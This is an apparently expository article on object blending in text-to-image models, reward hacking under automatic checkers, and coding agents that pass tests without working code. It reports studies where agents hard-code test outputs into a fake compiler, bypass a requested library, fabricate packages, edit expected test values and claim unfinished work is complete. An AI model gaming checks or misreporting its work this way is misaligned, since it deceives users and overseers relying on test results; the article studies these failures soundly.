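Wei, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing MMDiT-Based Text-to-Image Models for Similar Subject Generation*, traced the problem in Stable Diffusion 3, which processes the picture through 24 transformer blocks in turn. For "a bear and a panda", blocks 5 to 8 added the wrong information before blocks 9 to 12 distinguished the two animals, and the model drew two pandas. For "a cat and a dog", the model's two kinds of text encoder, which turn the prompt into numbers, gave conflicting positions for each animal. For "a duck and a goose", the encoders gave matching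 positions, but both words were strongest in the same place because the two birds look alike in the early, blurry stage.

The researchers wrote a penalty for each of these faults and added a check at step 5 of 28. If more than 20% of one subject's region overlaps with the others, the method starts again from the same noise and keeps that subject out of the disputed area. If the overlap persists, it abandons the attempt. GPT-4o-mini, a smaller version of GPT-4o, judged how often every subject appeared:

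| Similar subjects in the prompt | Stable Diffusion 3 | With Attend-and-Excite | With the method of Wei and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 68% | 70% | 91% |
| Three | 31% | 34% | 84% |
| Four | 23% | 24% | 69% |

The last column leaves out abandoned attempts. Without that filter, the figures for three and four subjects are 80% and 59%.

### Hybrids and missing objects

Overlapping attention can make a generator blend two objects or leave one out, and Wei and colleagues treat it as a warning of both faults. The result is a hybrid if features of both animals remain in the area of overlap, but one animal is missing if the other fills that area. Weak attention to a word, the fault that Attend-and-Excite addresses, explains a missing object but not a blend.

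Dutta and colleagues' hypothesis also fits missing or faint objects best. A picture dominated by a cat is close to the cat mode, but an equal mix of cat and dog may not be close to either animal's mode. Score composition can produce half-formed objects when the background is wrong or both prompts affect the same features, and an empty scene when there are many objects. This account applies to systems that combine separate scores, so it doesn't directly explain the hybrids that Chen and colleagues found in Stable Diffusion.

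These explanations also leave out what happens when developers train a model further against an automatic score, which can introduce blends of its own.

### How often newer models still blend objects

The 2026 papers show that blending persists in some widely used open models, but they don't report how often it happens or test the leading commercial systems of late 2026.

The widest comparison is in *AI-T2I*. Cao and colleagues argue that overlap often begins with scattering, in which the active patches for one word lie in several separate places. In one of their examples, a rabbit's ears end up on a bird. Their method pulls the scattered patches for each word together and pushes the centres of different words' maps apart. They measured success by having a model write a caption for each picture and calculating how similar the caption was to the prompt. For prompts with two coloured objects,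 the results were:

| Model | Without AI-T2I | With AI-T2I |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 0.765 | 0.838 |
| HunyuanDiT | 0.852 | 0.863 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 0.861 | 0.870 |
| Qwen-Image | 0.895 | 0.897 |

The method helped less on models that were already better, and it barely improved Qwen-Image. Cao and colleagues say that FLUX.1-dev and HunyuanDiT still sometimes leave out an object or mix the attributes of two objects. Qwen-Image usually drew both objects, though one was often incomplete.

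These figures are weak evidence about hybrid animals. The tests on the three newer models used pairs such as a car and a bench, which are much harder to confuse than a duck and a goose. The measures are also similarity scores, including one that takes the lower of the scores for the two phrases and barely penalised Chen and colleagues' cat-penguin hybrid.

It is easier to identify the prompts most likely to cause blending than to estimate how often blending happens. Wei and colleagues found that the standard two-object prompts were no longer difficult for Stable Diffusion 3, so they wrote new ones with similar subjects. Success on these fell steeply as the number of subjects rose from two to four. Qiu and colleagues also found more mixing between subjects with similar shapes, such as a leopard and a tiger, and expected newer models to reduce the problem without eliminating it.

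A person and an animal can blend too. *DIAMOND* (2026) presents a method for removing visual flaws. In a comparison on FLUX.1-dev, the method avoided an unintended human-animal character for a prompt with a cat and a lawyer. On some other prompts that combined two subjects, however, it shifted the anatomy towards one of them and replaced skin with fur. The paper attributes this to ambiguity in the prompt, and some people who ask for a cat and a lawyer may want a cat in a suit.

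## What do image models learn when a scoring model rewards them?

The way an image generator combines scores or attaches words to regions can produce hybrids, even without a checker that favors them. Many developers train a finished generator further by *reinforcement learning*. The generator draws pictures, an automatic checker gives each one a score called the *reward*, and training makes high-scoring pictures more likely.

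Jiang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *T2I-R1*, use a common version of this method. The generator draws several pictures for the same prompt, and each picture gets an *advantage*:

A = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Training makes pictures with a positive advantage more likely and pictures with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose the prompt is "a cat and a dog", and four pictures show a separate cat and dog, a single cat-dog hybrid, only a cat, and only a dog. If the reward is the share of the requested animals that a detector finds, and it finds both in the hybrid, the rewards are 1, 1, 0.5 and 0.5. Their average is 0.75 and their standard deviation is 0.25, so the advantages are 1, 1, −1 and −1. Training on this group discourages missing animals, but it encourages the hybrid as much as the separate cat and dog.

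Whether a real checker gives the hybrid full marks depends on how the checker works.

### Object detectors

*GENEVAL* (Ghosh, Hajishirzi and Schmidt, 2023) is a widely used test that relies on a detector that recognises 80 kinds of everyday object. For a prompt such as "a photo of a cat and a dog", a picture passes if the detector finds both objects with a confidence above 0.3. The test agreed with human judgments 83% of the time, while people agreed with each other 88% of the time.

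A lone hybrid can pass this test. Even if the detector's confidence scores for all labels had to sum to 1, it could give the same body 0.5 for "cat" and 0.4 for "dog". GenEval has stricter conditions for some other prompts, but doesn't apply them to plain two-object prompts. When the prompt specifies a number, the confidence threshold rises to 0.9, which one body could not reach for both labels if the scores summed to 1. When the prompt specifies a position, such as "a cat left of a dog", the centres of the two boxes must be a minimum distance apart, so a lone hybrid would fail.

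The test also gives hybrid animals few chances to appear. It picks its pairs at random, and only ten of the 80 kinds of object are animals, so about 1.4% of pairs, or one or two of the 99 two-object prompts, should consist of two animals. Stable Diffusion 1.5 scored 38% on these prompts in 2023, and *Infinity and Beyond* (Shahabadi, Sepasian and colleagues, 2025) measured 94% for a newer model, Infinity-8B. The rise is good evidence that newer models omit fewer objects, but almost no evidence about whether they produce fewer hybrid animals.

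*Grounding DINO* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) is a detector that accepts any names a user types and returns boxes labelled with them. It keeps unrelated names from influencing one another while it processes the text. It also scores each word separately for each box, so a high score for "cat" need not lower the score for "dog".

Jiang and colleagues base part of their reward on this detector. For a plain prompt, that part is the share of requested objects that the detector finds, so a convincing hybrid scores 1. Asking for "one cat and one dog" wouldn't help, because the reward checks the count for each name separately. The detector draws one "cat" box and one "dog" box on the hybrid, so both counts are correct.

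For a prompt that specifies a position, the reward is 0.6 times a position score plus 0.4 times the share of objects found. The position score is 1 if the objects are far enough apart in the right direction and 0 if the direction is wrong. Otherwise, it is the area shared by the boxes around the objects divided by the total area the boxes cover. Taken literally, this rule gives two boxes that coincide a position score of nearly 1, unless a slight offset counts as the wrong direction. It could therefore reward a model for drawing a cat and a dog in the same place when the prompt asks for them side by side.

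### Lists of questions

Another kind of checker turns the prompt into questions and has a model answer them from the picture. In *TIFA* (2023), Hu, Liu and colleagues use a language model to write two questions for each element of the prompt. For a dog, these could be "Is this a dog?", which should get the answer "yes", and "What animal is in the picture?", which should get the answer "dog". The score is the share of correct answers.

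The yes-or-no questions don't catch a convincing hybrid. The question "What animal is in the picture?" might, but TIFA's filter would probably remove it because it has no single right answer for this prompt. The filter has another language model answer the question from the prompt alone, and it drops the question unless this answer closely matches the expected one. The answer "a cat and a dog" is too different from the expected answer "cat" to pass.

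A question about the number of animals would reveal when an image shows a single cat-dog hybrid instead of a cat and a dog. But TIFA writes counting questions for words like "three", and "a cat and a dog" contains no such word. The prompt "two animals, a cat and a dog" would be more likely to lead to a counting question.

*Davidsonian Scene Graph* (Cho, Hu and colleagues, 2023) sets stricter rules for the questions. Each must cover a single fact, no two may duplicate each other, and together they must cover everything in the prompt and nothing else. The paper treats "What type of vehicle is this?" as a duplicate of "Is there a motorcycle?", so the question about the kind of animal would also be dropped. For "a cat and a dog", the remaining questions are "Is there a cat?" and "Is there a dog?", which together express the formula ∃x Cat(x) ∧ ∃y Dog(y).

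These rules make the score easier to interpret, but they exclude the question that would detect the hybrid, "Are the cat and the dog different animals?", because it goes beyond the wording of the prompt. A prompt for "a cat next to a dog" does produce a question about whether the cat is next to the dog. If the model correctly answers "no" for the hybrid, the score drops from 1 to 2/3.

### Learned preference scores

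A preference score comes from a model trained on people's rankings of generated pictures to predict which pictures people prefer. HPS and ImageReward are two such models. Each gives a picture one number that reflects both its beauty and its match with the prompt, without using a list of requirements.

Most people would presumably rank a separate cat and dog above a hybrid, so an accurate preference score would too. Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment*, found that HPS predicted people's choices 73% of the time, while the best model they tested reached 88%. With errors this common, an attractive hybrid could outscore a dull picture of two separate animals. But unlike a per-part check, a preference score doesn't guarantee the hybrid full marks.

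### Training Janus-Pro with four rewards

Hong and colleagues trained Janus-Pro, which draws a picture patch by patch, for about 3,000 steps with each of four rewards:

- HPS
- Grounding DINO
- ORM, a model that can examine pictures and that its developers fine-tuned to judge whether a picture matches its prompt
- HPS and Grounding DINO together

Training mostly improved the scores closest to the reward in use. With HPS, colours became vivid and oversaturated, while scores for matching the prompt fell. Measurements under HPS training began to collapse soon after step 1,200. With Grounding DINO or ORM, the model drew simpler scenes centred on the requested objects, and scores for human preference and image quality fell. Both results make sense, since bright colours raise a preference model's score and a large object in a plain scene is easy to detect.

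Structural faults appeared in objects with all four rewards. Besides the duplicated limbs, overlapping outlines and human body with a bear's head, the pictures included tennis rackets with impossible shapes. The researchers found these faults by inspecting examples, which shows that the faults still occur after training with each reward, but not how often they occur or how many of them the training caused.

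They then tested the rewards directly on 202 pairs of pictures. Both pictures in a pair came from the same prompt, and people had judged that one was clean and the other had an artifact (a visible flaw). A good reward should score the clean picture higher.

| Reward | Clean picture higher | Tie | Flawed picture higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounding DINO | 46 | 143 | 13 |
| ORM | 39 | 149 | 14 |
| HPS | 108 | 0 | 94 |
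| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 |
| ArtifactReward | 161 | 2 | 39 |

Grounding DINO gave both pictures the same score in 71% of the pairs. When the scores differed, the clean picture scored higher 78% of the time, about the same rate as with ArtifactReward, the researchers' own method. Grounding DINO's weakness is that it usually misses the flaw. In one example, both pictures of "a bird above a scissors" got a perfect 1.0. During training, a tie gives the flawed picture the same advantage as the clean one.

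HPS never gave both pictures in a pair the same score, but its choices were hardly better than chance. In all four example pairs that Hong and colleagues print with scores, including the bird and scissors, HPS rated the flawed picture slightly higher. Training on HPS could therefore reinforce a flaw, whereas a tie only fails to discourage it.

The pairs cover artifacts in general, not only merged objects. They show that these rewards miss many visible flaws, but not how often a reward would miss a cat-dog hybrid.

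### Adding a reward for clean pictures

ArtifactReward consists of a single question to Qwen2.5-VL, a general model that can examine pictures. At first, the question was whether the picture contained unrealistic artifacts. An automatic procedure then rewrote it repeatedly, using Qwen's mistakes on about 200 labelled pictures, and kept the versions that worked best. Qwen itself was not retrained. If those pictures overlapped with the 202 test pairs, the test would overstate the method's accuracy.

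The reward is the probability that the model answers "no":

P(no) / (P(yes) + P(no))

The question is about the whole picture, so the score can reflect faults that no individual requirement mentions. The final wording lists "blending errors", which should help the model catch a cat-dog hybrid. But it also instructs the model to ignore intentional surreal elements, and it doesn't mention the user's prompt. Without the prompt, the model can't distinguish a fantasy animal the user asked for from a failed attempt at two ordinary pets.

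Hong and colleagues repeated the training with ArtifactReward added to each of the other rewards. They then tested the resulting models on WISE, a set of prompts for which GPT-4o judges how realistic the pictures are and how well they match the prompt. The table gives the results with and without ArtifactReward for the versions of Janus-Pro with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters.

| Reward | Realism, 1B | Consistency, 1B | Realism, 7B | Consistency, 7B |
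|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 0.355 | 0.242 | 0.547 | 0.434 |
| HPS | 0.452 → 0.576 | 0.296 → 0.300 | 0.475 → 0.661 | 0.416 → 0.426 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.410 → 0.555 | 0.291 → 0.315 | 0.517 → 0.630 | 0.445 → 0.447 |
| ORM | 0.475 → 0.560 | 0.321 → 0.334 | 0.580 → 0.636 | 0.442 → 0.467 |
| HPS and Grounding DINO | 0.481 → 0.577 | 0.319 → 0.334 | 0.570 → 0.647 | 0.478 → 0.478 |

Realism improved by 0.06 to 0.19 in every case. Consistency improved by at most 0.025, and it didn't improve for the larger model with the combined reward. Beauty ratings often fell, which the researchers attribute to less exaggerated colour.

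WISE mainly tests world knowledge, such as whether a prompt for the traditional food of the Mid-Autumn Festival produces mooncakes. The gains in realism are therefore good evidence that ArtifactReward reduces visible flaws, but only indirect evidence that it separates merged objects.

The first row of the table also complicates the claim that the original rewards damaged the model. Without ArtifactReward, all four rewards made the smaller model's pictures more realistic than before training. On the larger model, HPS and Grounding DINO each reduced realism, while ORM and the combined reward increased it. If GPT-4o's rating of realism counts as the true standard, only two of these eight runs meet the researchers' definition of reward hacking. The other six left flaws in place but did not make the pictures less realistic overall.

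### Why combining rewards helped only in part

Jiang and colleagues average the scores from several checkers, including a preference model (HPS), an object detector and a question-answering model, partly to stop the generator from exploiting any one of them. This works when the checkers have different weaknesses. If HPS favours garish colours, for example, the detector can still penalise a picture whose objects have become unrecognisable.

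Averaging scores can't correct a fault that none of the scoring models detects. If each model gives the hybrid and the proper pair the same score, any weighted sum of those scores will also be the same for both. In the experiments of Hong and colleagues, training on HPS and Grounding DINO together was steadier than training on either alone, but the structural faults remained. Adding ArtifactReward to the larger mixture of scoring models from *T2I-R1* still raised realism from 0.495 to 0.558 on the smaller image model and from 0.593 to 0.645 on the larger one.

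Ba and colleagues offer another reason why sums of rewards fail. Some prompts allow higher scores than others, so a single target for all prompts can be higher than a good picture can score, and the generator learns shortcuts to reach it. Their method sets separate targets for each prompt, using pictures for which no other picture scores at least as high on every reward and higher on at least one. Human raters preferred its results in nearly 80% of comparisons. But the targets still depend on the rewards, so a hybrid that scores well on every reward could become one of them.

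### Writing the number in the picture

Image models exploited automatic checkers in earlier experiments too. In *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Black, Janner and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 1.4 on prompts that asked for a given number of animals. LLaVA, a model that can describe pictures, wrote a short description of each picture, and the reward measured how closely that description matched the prompt. Stable Diffusion learned to write something like the requested number in the picture instead of drawing the right number of animals. One picture had the words "sixx ttutttas" above eight turtles.

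This worked because text inside a picture can mislead LLaVA. The prompt "six turtles" requires turtles, and it requires that there be six. The eight animals met the first requirement and the lettering met the second. This is the opposite of merging, because the generator used two elements to meet requirements that one group of turtles should have met.

Black and colleagues knew of no general way to prevent such exploits, so they looked through the saved versions of each model and chose the last one before the pictures deteriorated. Later rewards, such as the one in *T2I-R1*, compare the requested number with the number of boxes that a detector draws. Lettering should not raise the reward under that rule, but Ghosh and colleagues note that a detector may draw one box around several overlapping objects of the same kind. Eight overlapping turtles could therefore count as six.

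### A face on every side

The second early case comes from systems that make 3D objects from text. Many of them rely on an ordinary image generator because 3D training data is scarce. These systems render the unfinished object from a random camera angle, use the image generator to work out how to make that view look more like the prompt, adjust the object, and repeat from other angles.

The resulting animals often have a face on the back of the head as well as the front. Researchers call this the *Janus problem*, after the two-faced Roman god (the model Janus-Pro is unrelated). The system duplicates the front view in places that should show a side or a back.

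*Taming Mode Collapse in Score Distillation for Text-to-3D Generation* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) attributes duplicated faces on 3D models to the usual methods maximising the probability of each view independently. Suppose a cat has only two views, and the image generator assigns a probability of 0.7 to the front and 0.3 to the back, because photographs usually show faces. A normal cat then scores 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 over the two views, while a cat with two faces scores 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49.

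Their remedy adds a term for *entropy*, a measure of how varied the views are, so that the score of one view depends on the others. In the two-view example, the entropy is 0 if both views show a face and about 0.69 if they differ. The average log probability is −0.36 for the two-faced cat and −0.78 for the proper one. Adding the entropy with a weight of 1 raises the proper cat's score to −0.09, which beats the two-faced cat's −0.36. But if the probabilities were 0.9 and 0.1, the proper cat would reach only −0.51 and still lose to the two-faced cat at −0.11. A strong enough preference for faces can outweigh the reward for variety unless the developers increase the weight on entropy.

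Asking for the missing view had already proved insufficient, since an image generator may draw the front of a peacock even when the prompt specifies the back (*Re-imagine the Negative Prompt Algorithm*, 2023). Other researchers turned to generators that produce several views together, such as MVDream. *Dream-in-Style* (2024) shows examples in which MVDream reduced the problem, but *ConsDreamer* (2025) reports that such systems often still have difficulty keeping shape and texture consistent between views.

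Checking the results automatically was also difficult. *A Quantitative Evaluation of Score Distillation Sampling Based Text-to-3D* (2024) tried to find repeated faces by extracting visual features from each frame of a video that circled the object, but found no good automatic method and relied on inspection by hand. Research on repeated faces has continued. *Debiasing Diffusion Priors via 3D Attention for Consistent Gaussian Splatting* (2025) calls inconsistency between views a pervasive challenge, with the Janus problem as its most prominent form. *Structural Energy Guidance for View-Consistent Text-to-3D Generation* (2026) again identifies the imbalance of viewpoints in the training pictures as a key cause, and presents a method that reduces the extra faces without retraining the image generator.

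## How can a program pass every test without working as a whole?

Programmers often test software one feature at a time, just as automatic image checkers usually look for each requested object separately. A *unit test* runs a small piece of a program on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one. A suite of unit tests is a conjunctive specification, because a program passes the suite only if it passes every test. *Automatic Programming* (2024) notes that any such list of inputs and expected outputs is an incomplete specification of what the program should do.

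Suppose a programmer wants a function that calculates the value of an expression with addition, multiplication and brackets. The suite has one test for each feature:

evaluate("2+3") = 5 ∧ evaluate("4×5") = 20 ∧ evaluate("(7)") = 7

A lookup table with three entries passes this suite by returning a stored answer for each input, such as 5 for "2+3". The table does no arithmetic, but it is the witness for all three features, so this is a case of merging.

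Another program has real code for each feature. If the text contains a plus sign, the program splits the text there, reads a number on each side and adds them. If the text has a multiplication sign but no plus sign, it splits the text there and multiplies. Otherwise, it removes any brackets and reads the number. These separate handlers can add or multiply any two numbers, but they can't calculate "2+3×4", because the addition code splits it into "2" and "3×4", and "3×4" is not a number.

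| Input | Correct answer | Lookup table | Separate handlers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2+3 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 4×5 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| (7) | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| 6+8 | 14 | no entry | 14 |
| 2+3×4 | 14 | no entry | error |

A new test of a single feature, such as "6+8", is enough to expose the lookup table, but only a test that combines features, such as "2+3×4", exposes the separate handlers. The programmer can fix the handlers by having the addition code call the whole function on each side of the plus sign, so that the multiplication code turns "3×4" into 12 before the addition.

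### Overfitted patches

Researchers in automated program repair met this problem long before coding agents existed. Their tools, such as GenProg, change a faulty program until it passes its tests. Researchers call a patch *plausible* if it passes the tests, *correct* if it also does what the developer's fix would do, and *overfitting* if it is plausible but not correct.

According to *Automated Patch Assessment for Program Repair at Scale* (2019), a 2015 study by Qi and colleagues found that 92% to 98% of the patches from three early program repair tools were overfitting, meaning they passed the tests without correctly fixing the bug. *Astor* (2018) reports that the vast majority of patches from GenProg and two similar tools avoided the bug by deleting functionality, which works if no test covers what was deleted.

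Later figures are lower, although they come from different bugs and tests. *Building to the Test* (Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz, 2026) cites a finding by Wang, Pradel and Liu that 29.6% of plausible patches for SWE-bench, a set of real software issues, behaved differently from the correct fix. *ComPass* (2026) still calls overfitting a significant challenge.

### SpecBench

SpecBench, by Zhao and colleagues, has agents write whole programs rather than patch existing ones. Its 30 tasks range from a reader for the JSON data format (about 1,500 lines of code) to an operating system kernel (about 110,000). For each task, the agent gets a written specification, unfinished starter code and visible tests of single features, and it can edit the code and rerun those tests many times. The specification includes a warning that people will use the features together, and the held-out tests check them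 in combination. Each task has a reference program that passes both the visible and the held-out tests, so it is possible to satisfy them all.

If s_val is the share of visible tests that a program passes and s_test is the share of held-out tests, then the gap is:

Δ = s_val − s_test

The researchers call Δ the "reward hacking gap". They tested Codex with GPT-5.2-Codex, Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6, and OpenCode with several other models. All of these models were less capable than the leading models of late 2026. The agents passed nearly all the visible tests but far fewer of the held-out ones. Claude Code's average gap was between 43 and 48 percentage points under each of three search strategies.

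Larger programs tended to have larger gaps. The 90th percentile of Δ, the value that one run in ten exceeds, rose by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in the length of the reference program. The abstract gives the figure as 28 and leaves out the percentile, which makes it sound like the growth of a typical gap. The largest gap was 21 points for programs under 10,000 lines and 100 points for programs over 25,000. Size accounts for only about a fifth of the variation (R² = 0.21).

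Zhao and colleagues attribute the trend to the number of connections between parts, which grows faster than the number of feature tests. Ten features form 45 pairs, for example, and a hundred form 4,950. The largest tasks also had fewer tests per line, averaging 54 visible tests to the smallest tasks' 53, although their reference programs were nine times as long. This may explain some of the growth in the gap.

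The researchers also compared models by their scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that covers many subjects. Weaker models had larger gaps. They scored almost the same as stronger models on the visible tests but lower on the held-out tests. Even the strongest models had some gap.

### A table in place of a compiler

A C compiler translates programs written in C into instructions for a processor. In one run, Codex was supposed to write one, but instead it compiled the test programs with GCC, an existing compiler, and stored their output in a 2,900-line table. Its "compiler" calculates a short fingerprint of each program's text, looks it up in the table and produces instructions that print the stored output. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones.

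Earlier in the same run, Codex had written a real compiler of 7,900 lines, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. AIDE, the search program that managed the run, selects candidates by their visible scores, so it chose the table. Selecting by held-out scores would have favored the compiler, because the table passed 0% of those tests.

The genuine compiler also shows that Δ doesn't measure quality. Its gap was only 10 points, although it failed more than half of the held-out tests. Some compilers from other runs didn't work at all and had a gap of 0.

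The table at least contains correct answers, but a program can also pass by returning a value that counts as equal to anything. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic described this method in 2025, according to *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues, 2026).

The SQL database that scored 100% and 35% has the opposite structure, with a separate handler for each feature. Its handlers needed to share counts as well as columns. For example, a query for cities with more than ten employees has to pass each city's count from GROUP BY to HAVING, which filters groups. The 35% is a rough figure because the SQL task has only 11 held-out tests, so each test changes the score by about nine points.

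The fake compiler uses one table to pass the visible tests for arithmetic, loops and every other feature. The database has a separate part for each feature, but those parts don't share the information they need. New tests of single features would expose the compiler's table immediately but could easily miss the fault in the database.

### A compiler tested only on valid programs

Zhao and colleagues also tested Claude's C Compiler, which was not built for SpecBench. They present it as the product of continuous human supervision. But Carlini, who ran the project, writes in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* that sixteen copies of Claude worked in parallel "without active human intervention" while he put most of his effort into the tests and tools that guided them. The project is therefore better evidence about carefully designed tests than about human code review.

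The compiler passed 97.8% of the visible tests and 83.3% of the held-out ones, a gap of 14.5 points. The median gap for agents that attempted the same task with AIDE was 55 points.

This gap came mostly from 61 composition tests with invalid programs, which a C compiler should reject. For example, the compiler accepted a program that defines the same variable twice and one that stores a word in a variable meant for a number. The totals imply that it accepted more than 40 of the 61. It passed more than 97% of the composition tests that used valid programs, so combining features caused little of the gap.

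The compiler's main test suite during development was the GCC torture suite, which contains over 900 valid C programs. Tests like these can catch a compiler rejecting valid code, but not accepting invalid code. The result looks more like an ordinary gap in the tests than reward hacking, which is how Zhao and colleagues classify it.

The 14.5-point gap also understates how much worse the compiler did on unfamiliar tests. Of the 299 held-out tests, 150 came from the torture suite, so they were not new to this compiler. If it passed all 150, it passed about 99 of the other 149, or 66%. The gap on unfamiliar tests would then be about 31 points.

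Carlini did find parts that failed only in combination, but they were files in the source code of Linux, the operating system he wanted Claude's compiler to build. To find faults, he compiled most of the files with GCC and the rest with Claude's compiler, then checked whether the result worked. After this method had dealt with the faults in individual files, he still had to search for pairs of files that worked separately but failed together.

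### Gaming, inability and oversight

When Zhao and colleagues inspected the programs, failures to combine features and gaps in unusual cases were much more common than deliberate exploits such as the lookup table. This suggests less deliberate gaming than they imply when they write that a positive Δ reflects an agent gaming the tests.

An agent can also produce a large gap between visible and held-out pass rates without gaming the tests. Suppose it fixes each feature until all the visible tests pass, but each feature still fails in one new situation out of ten. If these failures are independent, a held-out test that combines four features passes with a probability of 0.9⁴, or about 66%, which is 34 points below the visible pass rate.

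SpecBench's held-out tests are both unfamiliar to the agent and more complex than the tests in its other suite, so a program can fail them for either reason. In the toy example, the lookup table fails because the input is new, and the separate handlers fail because the input combines features. Adding a suite of unfamiliar single-feature tests would help separate these causes. Inability explains the larger gaps of weaker models at least as well as gaming does, because a weaker model is less likely to be able to build the shared structure that a large program needs.

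More recent models still do worse on hidden tests than on visible ones, and cheating explains very little of the difference. *OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra, on 26 long engineering tasks. Some test cases were available to the models while they worked, and others were hidden. Scores averaged 18 points lower on the hidden cases, a difference the researchers call the "deployment gap". They gave a zero to any run in which deliberate cheating affected the result, but this changed the scores of only eight of the 2,912 runs. The models also overestimated their own hidden scores by an average of 21 points, which suggests that they often failed to notice the weakness, although a model could also exaggerate on purpose.

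Agents make similar mistakes when they write the tests themselves. In *FeatureArc* (2026), where agents add features to a program in stages, 73.8% of stages ended with the agent's own tests passing. Only 52.7% of those stages passed the hidden tests, hardly more than the 50.4% for all stages. An agent has little reason to game a test it wrote to check its own work, so these failures seem more likely to be oversights. In about 18% of the failed stages, the hidden tests would not compile with the agent's code. The most common reasons included missing functions and functions that expected the wrong type of input.

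Held-out tests may not be the best way to find deliberate exploits either. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) found that a language model judge was highly effective in clear cases, and that held-out tests improved detection only minimally.

### A demo in place of a library

A program can also pass both visible and held-out tests while the requested part is missing. Ma and colleagues asked agents to rebuild an interactive data table for web pages as a reusable library (code that other programs can call). The agents had a working version in another framework to copy. Testing such a library requires putting it on a page and clicking on things, so the 222 tests ran on a demo page that was supposed to use the library.

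The researchers ran GitHub Copilot's coding agent 18 times, with either Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5. In the six runs without access to the tests, the agents wrote real but unfinished libraries, which later passed between 148 and 189 tests. In the other twelve runs, the agents could run the tests as they worked but couldn't read the test code. Eleven of these agents ran the tests, and each passed 221 or 222.

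In seven of those eleven, the demo page had its own code for at least one of the four features the researchers inspected, such as sorting or resizing columns, and the library's version was unused or missing. The instructions had explicitly asked for reusable parts, not a demo.

To confirm this, the researchers disabled the library's code for a feature and ran the tests again. This resembles *mutation testing*, in which testers plant faults in a program to see whether its tests detect them. In one run, all 29 resizing tests still passed, whereas 12 of the 29 failed in a run where the demo actually used the library. More tests of the demo page would not have solved the problem, because the page behaved correctly. Δ could be zero even though nobody could reuse the code.

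Ma and colleagues find evidence for both gaming and incompetence. One agent planned to "implement only the behavior the harness can observe", which suggests it knew what the tests would miss. But agents also described complete libraries in their final messages when the code had none, which may mean they hadn't noticed. The experiment covers two models and one task, so it can't show how common the behaviour is.

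### Fabricated dependencies

Most programs rely on code packages written by other people, called *dependencies*. Programmers often replace a dependency with a simple stand-in during testing, for example to avoid sending real payments. This is legitimate as long as everybody knows about the stand-in and it behaves like the real component. *Executable but Unfaithful* (2026) tested how well six language models and three coding agents wrote such stand-ins. The agents were much better at producing tests that ran, but passing tests could hide differences between the stand-in's behaviour and the real component's. More time helped the agents get tests running but did not make the stand-ins more faithful.

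In *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents*, Matter (2026) studied agents that install what a program needs and then run its tests. He built small programs that each required a package the agent had no legitimate way to get. For instance, one package was on a private server that the agent had no password for. The tests could pass only if the agent wrote a fake package or changed the tests.

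In the first runs, almost every agent wrote a fake package after the normal installation failed. The two systems that ran the agents, Repo2Run and SetupX, mostly reported success. Repo2Run checks only that the testing tool can find and load the tests, not that they pass. SetupX reported success even though it has separate agents that look for faults in the installation.

The same thing happened in a modified version of a real project, where a test checked a signature that depended on a secret key. SetupX's agent searched for the key and tried to guess it, then made one up and wrote a package that returned it. It also changed the expected signature in the test, so the key and signature matched even though neither was genuine.

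Forbidding stand-ins helped only a little. The agent fabricated the package in all 16 runs when SetupX's instructions had no rule against it, and in 15 of 24 runs when they did. Some agents quoted the rule and then broke it. One wrote that it should report the failure, then reconsidered and described the fake package as "providing the missing dependency that the project requires". Matter warns that what the agents wrote before they acted does not necessarily explain why they acted.

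These runs don't fit neatly into either gaming or inability. The agents could not possibly complete the task, and the fault was that they made it look complete instead of reporting the problem. Matter therefore built a simpler agent and tested several ways to encourage reporting. The table shows how many of 16 runs ended with tests that passed illegitimately:

| Measure | Qwen3.5-Plus | GPT-5.6 Luna |
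|---|---|---|
| None | 16 | 16 |
| A tool for reporting problems | 16 | 16 |
| A general policy against reward hacking | 16 | 16 |
| Policy and reporting tool | 16 | 5 |
| Policy and reporting tool, with a ban on stand-ins | 2 | 0 |
| A direct instruction to stop, explain and not use stand-ins | 3 | 0 |
| The direct instruction, with a reporting tool that ends the run | 0 | 0 |

The general policy mentioned "mock or fake data" but not fake packages, and naming the forbidden behaviour made a large difference. Qwen also needed an easy way to stop. With the direct instruction alone, it fabricated a package in only 3 of 16 runs, but in the other 13 it kept working until it reached the 60-step limit. None of the measures stopped the agents from setting up a similar program whose dependencies were available.

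Matter then tried the last combination in the original systems, using Qwen. When he added it to their existing text commands, the tests still passed illegitimately in all 16 Repo2Run runs and in 7 of 16 SetupX runs. Letting the agent report a problem through the same kind of tool call as its other actions reduced the number to zero in SetupX, but only to 13 in Repo2Run. The Repo2Run number fell to zero only after Matter also stopped reminding the agent after every step to make the tests pass, and replaced the prompt with one that put less emphasis on passing them.

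## Why do geometric searches put separate elements in the same place?

A geometric search looks for positions of points, shapes or components that score well on some measurement. Many scores improve as elements move closer together, as the energy score did for the carbon atoms that ended up on a single point. A checker can measure every distance in a finite arrangement, whereas no test suite can run a program on every possible input. But computers usually calculate distances with limited precision, so the checker can still miss a tiny gap.

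### A polygon with crowded corners

AlphaEvolve (Google DeepMind, 2025) uses Gemini language models to write and modify programs. An automatic checker scores what the programs produce, and the next round of changes starts from the best-scoring programs.

In *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) tried AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), it improved slightly on the best known solution to 23 of them and matched it on 36. For most problems, AlphaEvolve wrote programs that searched for solutions. Each program could try millions of arrangements within a time limit, such as 100 seconds, so it was likely to find even a very narrow loophole in the checker.

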